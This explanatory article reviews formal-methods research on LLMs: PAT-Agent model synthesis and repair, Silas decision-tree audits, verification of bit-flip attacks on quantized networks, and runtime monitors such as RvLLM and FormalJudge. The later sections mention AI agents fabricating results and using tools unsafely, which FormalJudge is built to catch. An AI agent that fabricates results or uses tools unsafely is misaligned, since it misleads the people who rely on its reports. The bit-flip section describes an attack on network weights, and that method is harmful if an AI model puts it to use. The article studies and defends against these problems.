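A planning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the constants, variables and actions from the description, along with the conditions under which each action can happen. It also adds common-sense facts that the description omits, such as that a car needs fuel to drive. It then writes a line-by-line plan in English. A second LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turns the plan into CSP#, using notes on common syntax errors and the most similar worked example from a small collection. PAT then checks each property and compares the result with what the user expected.

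If there is a mismatch, repair begins. In the car example, the first model had no deadlock and never let anyone lock the key inside, but it let the car drive with nobody in it. In the path PAT returned, the owner walks up, picks up the key, unlocks and opens the door, gets in, starts the engine and gets out again, and the car drives off.

PAT-Agent looks for the action most likely to be at fault, giving priority to actions that come late in the path or appear in it often. Here that is the last action, driving off. Because the car did something it should never do, PAT-Agent advises the LLM to tighten the conditions for that action by requiring the driver to be inside. If something that should happen never did, it would advise loosening them. The LLM edits the model and PAT checks it again, for up to five rounds. If the model still fails, the user gets the latest version and its counterexample.

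One round may not be enough to fix even this fault. If the model also lets the driver get out while the car is moving, PAT will find a second path to the same bad state, and the LLM will have to fix that too.

### Forty systems

Zuo and colleagues tested PAT-Agent on 40 systems with 133 assertions in total. Of these systems, 26 came from PAT's own library, eight from a collection of exercises for another modelling language, Alloy, and six from a textbook on concurrency. They compared it with LLMs that wrote the CSP# directly, with the same syntax notes and examples but no plan and no repair:

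| Method | Systems meeting every requirement | Assertions met |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 47.5% | 63.2% |
| o3-mini, direct | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PAT-Agent without planning | 60% | 75.9% |
| PAT-Agent without repair | 75% | 80.5% |
| PAT-Agent | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with direct generation is a little unfair, because the LLMs got one attempt and PAT-Agent got up to six. The fairest single comparison is between Claude alone and Claude with a plan but no repair, since each had one attempt. The plan raised the share of fully successful systems from 47.5% to 75%. It also removed every syntax error; without the plan, a quarter of the models didn't compile.

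Repair then raised the number of successful systems from 30 to 40. It fixed only one of the ten in the first round, four more in the second, and the other five in rounds three to five. So the counterexamples helped, although the LLM often failed to make good use of the first one.

The combination of LLMs also mattered. Zuo and colleagues tried five others in the same pipeline, and each succeeded fully on between 67.5% and 85% of systems. If they chose o3-mini and Claude because that pair did best on these 40 systems, it would probably do somewhat worse on 40 new ones.

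### The perfect score

The larger problem with the 100% is that PAT-Agent repairs each model against the same assertions that decide its score, like a student who may resubmit an exam five times with the marker's corrections. The score is useful evidence that PAT-Agent can respond to corrections, but weak evidence that its models are correct in ways the assertions don't test.

There were also few assertions to check, about three per system. If the action that makes the car drive were deleted from the repaired model, the model would be useless but would still pass all three assertions that Zuo and colleagues list for the simplified car. The owner could still get in and out and switch the engine on and off, so there would be no deadlock. The key would be as safe as before, and the car would never drive without a driver because it would never drive at all.

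This isn't a far-fetched failure. The standard repair for a safety violation is to tighten the conditions on an action, and an LLM that tightens them too far will produce exactly this car. The remedy is to add a requirement that the car can drive with its owner inside:

```
#define driveWithOwner (carMotion == drive && ownerPos == inCar);
#assert car reaches driveWithOwner;
```

The expected result is "valid". PAT would find no such state in the car that can't drive, report the mismatch and start another round of repair. A car that can make only one journey would still pass the check, so the user may need further requirements. As in the example of the larger of two numbers, someone has to think of each requirement, and each rules out one kind of error.

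A better experiment would hold back some assertions, repair the model using the rest, and then test it on those held back. The user study comes closer to this. Twenty people with two to eight years of computer science modelled four systems, including the car. Ten used PAT-Agent, and the other ten could use anything else, including LLMs. Seven people in each group had no experience with PAT.

| | With PAT-Agent | Without |
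|---|---|---|
| Average time per system | 12.9 minutes | 17.1 minutes |
| Assertions written correctly | 99.6% | 75.0% |
| Reference assertions with the right result | 96.9% | 66.3% |

The last row matters most because the reference assertions were part of the task and didn't depend on how well participants wrote their own. On that measure, PAT-Agent's users scored just short of perfect. This is good evidence that the tool helps beginners express requirements they already have. But Zuo and colleagues gave everyone a clear list of requirements, so the study didn't test whether users would have noticed a missing one.

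All three LLMs in the main test date from January or February 2025, and today's models would probably do much better at writing CSP# directly. The gap between PAT-Agent and direct generation may therefore be much smaller now. But a better LLM won't change what the assertions cover unless it also suggests new ones.

### Event-B and hardware

Zuo and colleagues said they hoped to extend PAT-Agent to other formal languages, including Event-B. A group that includes Zuo and Dong did so in "Event-B Agent: Towards LLM Agent for Formal Model Synthesis and Repair", published at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026. Like CSP#, Event-B describes a system through events that can occur only under certain conditions. As in the refinement calculus, the engineer starts with a simple, abstract version and adds detail in steps, each with conditions to prove.

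*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites both the Event-B work and the POPL paper, and applies stepwise refinement to hardware. Engineers use RTL (register-transfer level) code to describe a chip's circuits. The method is promising for hardware because a software update cannot repair a circuit once it is in silicon.

### Proofs for existing code

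Refine4LLM builds a program and its proof together. In Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 open-source libraries, Claude wrote proofs about existing code. If all 180 million lines of proof mentioned in the title of Smith's report belong to those libraries, the average is about 1.5 million lines per library. No team of human experts could have written that much at a reasonable cost.

The complaint that formal methods cost too much is therefore out of date, at least where many programs can share a specification. The rule that a program must never write outside the memory set aside for an array means the same thing in an image-decoding library as in a file-compression library, so an expert who states it well once can use it for both. Proving that the image decoder follows this rule doesn't show that it produces the right image. To prove that, someone must specify what the right image is, and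 the next library will need its own specification of correct output. The effort needed to produce proofs has fallen much faster than the effort needed to write specifications, and both Singapore tools still need a person to supply or approve the specification.

The 123 libraries also weaken one argument for refinement. Building a program in small, provable steps was attractive partly because finished code was so hard to verify. If an LLM can now verify finished code at scale, a developer may prefer to write code in the usual way and have it verified later. With refinement, a failed proof can still be traced to one small step, and a reader can follow how each line of code came from the specification. This helps people who need to understand a program as well as trust it, but it is a narrower case for refinement than the one Cai and his co-authors could make in January 2025.

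## Checking the AI system itself

Refine4LLM and PAT-Agent check what an LLM has written. Once the provers accept a program, the user runs it without the LLM, so the LLM's unreliability no longer matters. That doesn't help when the AI system makes the decision itself, such as whether a used car is worth buying or whether a passenger has broken the law. Dong and his co-authors have also tried to check such systems directly. They got the strongest guarantees from proofs about trained models, though only for models far simpler than an LLM.

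### Decision trees as logic

Dong co-founded Silas, a commercial machine-learning tool, according to his National University of Singapore page. He and six colleagues published its design in a journal in 2021. Silas learns decision trees, which sort cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree is a logical rule, so a very small tree for used cars might consist of two:

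- If the car has done under 60,000 miles, it is a good buy.
- If the car has done 60,000 miles or more, it is a bad buy.

In the 2019 preprint, Bride and colleagues imagine that a manufacturer has recalled every car of one model and year. A dealer wants to be sure that the system never recommends one. An SMT solver can look for a car that the first rule recommends and the dealer's requirement forbids:

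miles < 60,000 ∧ model = C ∧ year = 2008

The solver will find such a car, perhaps a 2008 model C with 40,000 miles. If no such car could exist, the solver would have proved that the tree meets the requirement for every possible car, including cars unlike any in the training data.

In practice Silas combines the predictions of hundreds of trees, and it audits each tree separately. This works because there are only two classes, so the combined model can classify a car as a good buy only if at least one tree does. If no tree classifies a recalled car as a good buy, the whole model won't either.

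The shortcut fails with three classes. Suppose one tree gives class A 50%, B 10% and C 40%, and another gives A 10%, B 50% and C 40%. Neither tree chooses C, but the averages are 30%, 30% and 40%, so the combined model chooses C. The shortcut can also reject a good model, because a single tree that recommends recalled cars makes the whole model fail the audit, even if 999 others always outvote it.

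In return, the audit is fast. On a dataset of about 73,000 used cars, it checked 1,000 trees, each up to 32 questions deep, in under 20 minutes. An earlier method avoids rejecting good models by considering every combination of the trees' results, but it could handle only 25 trees of depth 20. The logical design didn't make Silas a worse predictor. On ten million flight records, its predictions were slightly better than those of two established tools, and it finished in 196 seconds, compared with about 1,200 for the other tools.

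When a model fails the audit, Silas can train a replacement that is certain to pass. It removes the training examples that conflict with the requirement and builds the requirement into every tree. A programmer could get the same guarantee by putting an ordinary check for recalled cars in front of any classifier. The audit is more useful than the retraining because it can show that a model already in use breaks a rule.

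### What a robustness proof says

A neural network has no rules to read off. It multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Researchers can still prove some things about it, most often robustness. If a network N sorts images into classes, it is robust around an image x, within a distance r, when

N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most r.

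Testing cannot establish this. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and if each could take just three values, there would be about 10³⁷⁴ images to try. A proof instead uses bounds on the network's outputs that hold for all the images at once. But it covers only a single image and its close neighbours, and it doesn't show that the network's answer is right, since a network that labels every image as a 7 is also perfectly robust.

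In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended such proofs from altered images to damaged networks. Yedi Zhang, who also led the position paper, is the first author, and Dong is the last. Small devices often store a network's weights as whole numbers of four or eight bits, a form of compression called quantization. An attacker can sometimes flip one of these bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of the memory chip. If the first bit of 01010101 flips, the stored weight changes from 85 to −43.

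Their smallest example is a network with two outputs, which chooses the class with the larger output. For one input, the outputs are 0 and −1/7, so it chooses the first class. The second output depends on a weight stored as −1, which stands for −1/7. Flipping one of its four bits turns the −1 into −2, −3, −5 or 7. The first three values all leave the second output between −5/7 and −2/7. That whole range is below 0, so a single calculation shows that none of these three flips changes the chosen class. The last value raises the second output to 1, and the network chooses the wrong class.

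On larger networks, the tool similarly bounds the effect of many flips at once. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it uses a slower, exact solver.

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They set 165 tasks, each combining a network, a property that the undamaged network had, and a limit of one, two or four flipped bits in a single weight or other parameter. In 133 tasks the tool found an attack that would break the property, in 14 it proved that no such attack exists, and in the other 18 it ran out of time. Vulnerable parameters were more common in the early layers, so engineers could protect those first.

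The method handles only networks far smaller than an LLM. On a digit-recognition network with 500 hidden neurons (the units between input and output), the tool settled 306 of 360 tasks within the limit of one hour per task. That network has roughly 120,000 weights, compared with billions in an LLM. The largest network in the experiments had 5,120 hidden neurons.

### Why LLMs are harder

In the draft position paper *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, Dong and his co-authors give three reasons why formal verification is hard to apply to LLMs. An LLM can respond differently to the same input, the number of possible inputs is enormous, and nobody has a formal specification of how it should behave.

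The first reason is the weakest. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can turn off the random choice, or try to prove something about the probabilities.

Robustness is harder to prove for language than for images because similar images form a simple mathematical region and similar sentences don't. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a 7 looking like a 7, whereas adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer. The number of inputs isn't the obstacle, since robustness proofs already cover far more images than the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-piece prompts possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces.

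This is part of the third problem, the lack of a specification, which would remain even if computers were fast enough to analyse an LLM completely.

### Catching contradictions at runtime

The position paper therefore recommends runtime verification of an LLM's answers. An expert need only specify particular things that an answer must not get wrong. Zhang, Lee and colleagues tried this with a tool called RvLLM in their paper *RVLLM* (2025). Dong is again the last author, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

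The expert writes if-then rules. Singapore forbids chewing gum on trains, which becomes

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

where ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The expert also describes each term in ordinary language, so ChewGum(x) covers anyone who chews gum or tries to.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, Alex is chewing gum on a train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. An LLM first extracts the facts that Alex and the stranger are both on the railway and that Alex is chewing gum. Nothing in the story indicates whether the stranger is chewing gum too, so RvLLM records this as unknown.

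RvLLM then applies the rule to each person. If a rule's conclusion offers alternatives, RvLLM first splits the rule. For example, it splits "a passenger has a ticket or a pass" into "a passenger without a ticket has a pass" and "a passenger without a pass has a ticket". The gum rule needs no splitting. Alex is on the railway, so the rule implies that Alex is not chewing gum, which contradicts the extracted facts. RvLLM reports this as a violation.

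The rule is a little odd because it states a legal duty as if it were a fact. RvLLM also derives from it that the stranger isn't chewing gum, which no law can establish. This is harmless when only contradictions count, but it could cause errors in a system that later used the conclusion.

When the rules produce a new claim instead of a contradiction, RvLLM can query the LLM about it. Suppose an LLM states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, an easy mistake to make by comparing 12 with 2. The expert's rule is that if x > y and z > 0, then x × z > y × z. With z = 10, it follows that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM queries the LLM about whether this is true, and the LLM answers no, so at least one of its two answers must be wrong.

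Zhang and colleagues gave each of 13 LLMs 100 comparisons like this. With one small LLM, the step that extracts facts failed every time. Across the other twelve, RvLLM caught 118 of the 122 wrong answers it could process and raised 14 false alarms. A calculator would have caught every wrong answer, but the same method could work on subjects where a calculator can't check the answers. However, the method depends on the LLM contradicting itself, so an LLM that also stated that 151.2 is greater than 152 would pass.

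### The transit-law test

A more realistic test used 304 short scenes on Singapore's railways, 280 of which contained a violation. It took a research scientist three days to turn 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. The same LLM judged each scene and extracted the facts for RvLLM, and a violation counted as caught if either the LLM or RvLLM flagged it. These are the results for four of the 13 LLMs:

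| LLM | Violations caught: alone | Violations caught: with RvLLM | Safe scenes cleared: alone | Safe scenes cleared: with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |

Under this scoring, adding RvLLM could never reduce the number of violations caught, but the same is true of adding random guesses. The gains are meaningful only in comparison with another second check, and the obvious one is to ask the LLM twice. If GPT-4.1 had a second, independent 57.7% chance of catching each violation, it would catch 1 − 0.423² = 82% of them, about as many as with RvLLM. In practice, asking twice would catch fewer, since an LLM tends to miss the same things again.

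For Gemini, the same calculation gives 60%, far below the 87.2% it reached with RvLLM. So RvLLM probably did help Gemini, although the logic may not be the reason. To extract the facts, the LLM has to look for each thing on an expert's list, and Gemini might have done just as well with the 31 rules as a checklist in plain English. The main text of the paper doesn't compare RvLLM with either alternative.

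The increase in false alarms is hard to judge because there were few safe scenes. Zhang and colleagues report 24, but their percentages fit 23. With 23 scenes, GPT-4.1's decline amounts to one scene and Gemini's to four. Four false alarms in 23 scenes are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 39%.

Even so, the false-positive rate matters, because most passengers obey the law. If ten of 1,000 scenes contained a violation, then at the measured rates Gemini with RvLLM would catch about nine of them but also flag around 170 scenes with no violation, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. That could be acceptable for a system that picks out scenes for a person to review, but not for one that issues fines.

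Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to the LLM that extracts the facts. If the LLM records that a passenger holding a packet of gum is chewing some, RvLLM will flag a violation that never happened, even though its deduction from that incorrect fact is valid.

### Errors in algebra

The third experiment shows more clearly how much depends on those facts. Twelve LLMs solved 40 inequality problems from Singapore school examinations and made 144 mistakes in total. RvLLM had rules for three common kinds of error: wrong factorisation, wrong intervals and unchecked endpoints. With DeepSeek-V3 extracting the facts, it caught 45 of the 144 mistakes. It caught between 10% and 52% of the mistakes made by each LLM.

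Most of the mistakes RvLLM missed were ones its rules didn't cover. The rules applied to only 61 mistakes, and RvLLM caught 45 of them, which is a respectable result. More rules would extend the coverage. But when Zhang and colleagues kept the same rules and logic and used a weaker LLM, Qwen 2.5 32B, to extract the facts, the number caught fell from 45 to 23. They examined only wrong answers, so the results don't show how often RvLLM would flag a correct solution.

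They also acknowledge that their rule language is too limited for more complex knowledge. For example, it has no operators for time, unlike the temporal logic in PAT, so it is poorly suited to a requirement such as "always check the customer's identity before making a payment". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, and cites a study of household agents in which monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. But this weakness is common, and the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

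### Rules for newer agents

The LLMs in the RvLLM tests date from early 2025 or before. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar division of labour to newer ones, including agents based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. FormalJudge checks a record of what an agent did. It reads prices, dates and other structured data directly, and uses an LLM only for facts that need interpretation. An SMT solver then does the logical reasoning. An LLM derives the rules from the user's instructions, so no expert writes them.

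In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but FormalJudge rejects the plan because the hotel starts a day too early.

The formal rule in this example is wrong. It requires the hotel booking to start on *or after* the day of arrival, so a booking from 20 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. This gap is easy to miss even in a two-line example, and FormalJudge does not require an expert to look at the rule.

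Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with LLMs that judged the agents' records unaided. In all the comparisons below, Claude 4.5 Opus was the judging LLM and Gemini 3 Pro the agent:

| Test | LLM alone | LLM with a tidied record | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of tools | 58.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Fabricated results | 60.8% | 69.2% | 89.6% |

The middle column gives a kind of comparison that the transit-law test lacked. On unsafe use of tools, most of the improvement came from giving the LLM a better-organised record, and formal logic added only four points. On fabricated results, FormalJudge did much better, perhaps because it checks the agent's actions and ignores its explanations.

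The "correct" verdicts in these tests came from a vote among three LLMs, including Claude 4.5 Opus itself. The percentages therefore measure agreement with other LLMs, and any mistake those LLMs share would count as a right answer. Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to its own LLM steps, which misread either the user's instructions or the record.

Better LLMs should make fewer such errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of LLM translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans and their expected behaviour into a form that a model checker could compare. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 96.3%. The tasks are different, and the second used a simplified set of problems, so the gap doesn't measure progress,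 but it does suggest that poor translation is not a permanent limit on this approach. GPT-5 is about a year old now, and today's models may do better.

### Questions with known answers

The draft of the position paper also describes a way to test LLMs for factual errors. Like any testing, it offers no guarantee, but it doesn't need an expert to mark the answers.

The method starts from a database of facts such as "the Raffles Hotel is in Singapore" and "Singapore is in Southeast Asia". A program uses logical rules to combine them into new facts, such as that the Raffles Hotel is in Southeast Asia. It then turns each new fact into a question with a known answer. It can also generate the opposite question, whether the hotel is *outside* Southeast Asia. An LLM that answers yes to both must be wrong at least once. Because the program can produce a huge number of questions, many of them will not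 have appeared in the LLM's training data.

The LLM must also explain its reasoning, which another program compares with the original chain of facts. If the LLM places the hotel in Kuala Lumpur, it has a fact wrong. If it places the hotel in Singapore but outside Southeast Asia, it may have both facts but have failed to combine them. Giving the LLM a reference source might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

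The answers are only as reliable as the database and the rules. The chaining rule works for "is in" but not for "borders". Malaysia borders Thailand and Thailand borders Laos, but Malaysia and Laos are hundreds of kilometres apart. A program that applied the rule to borders would mark correct answers as wrong, so someone has to decide which rules suit which facts.
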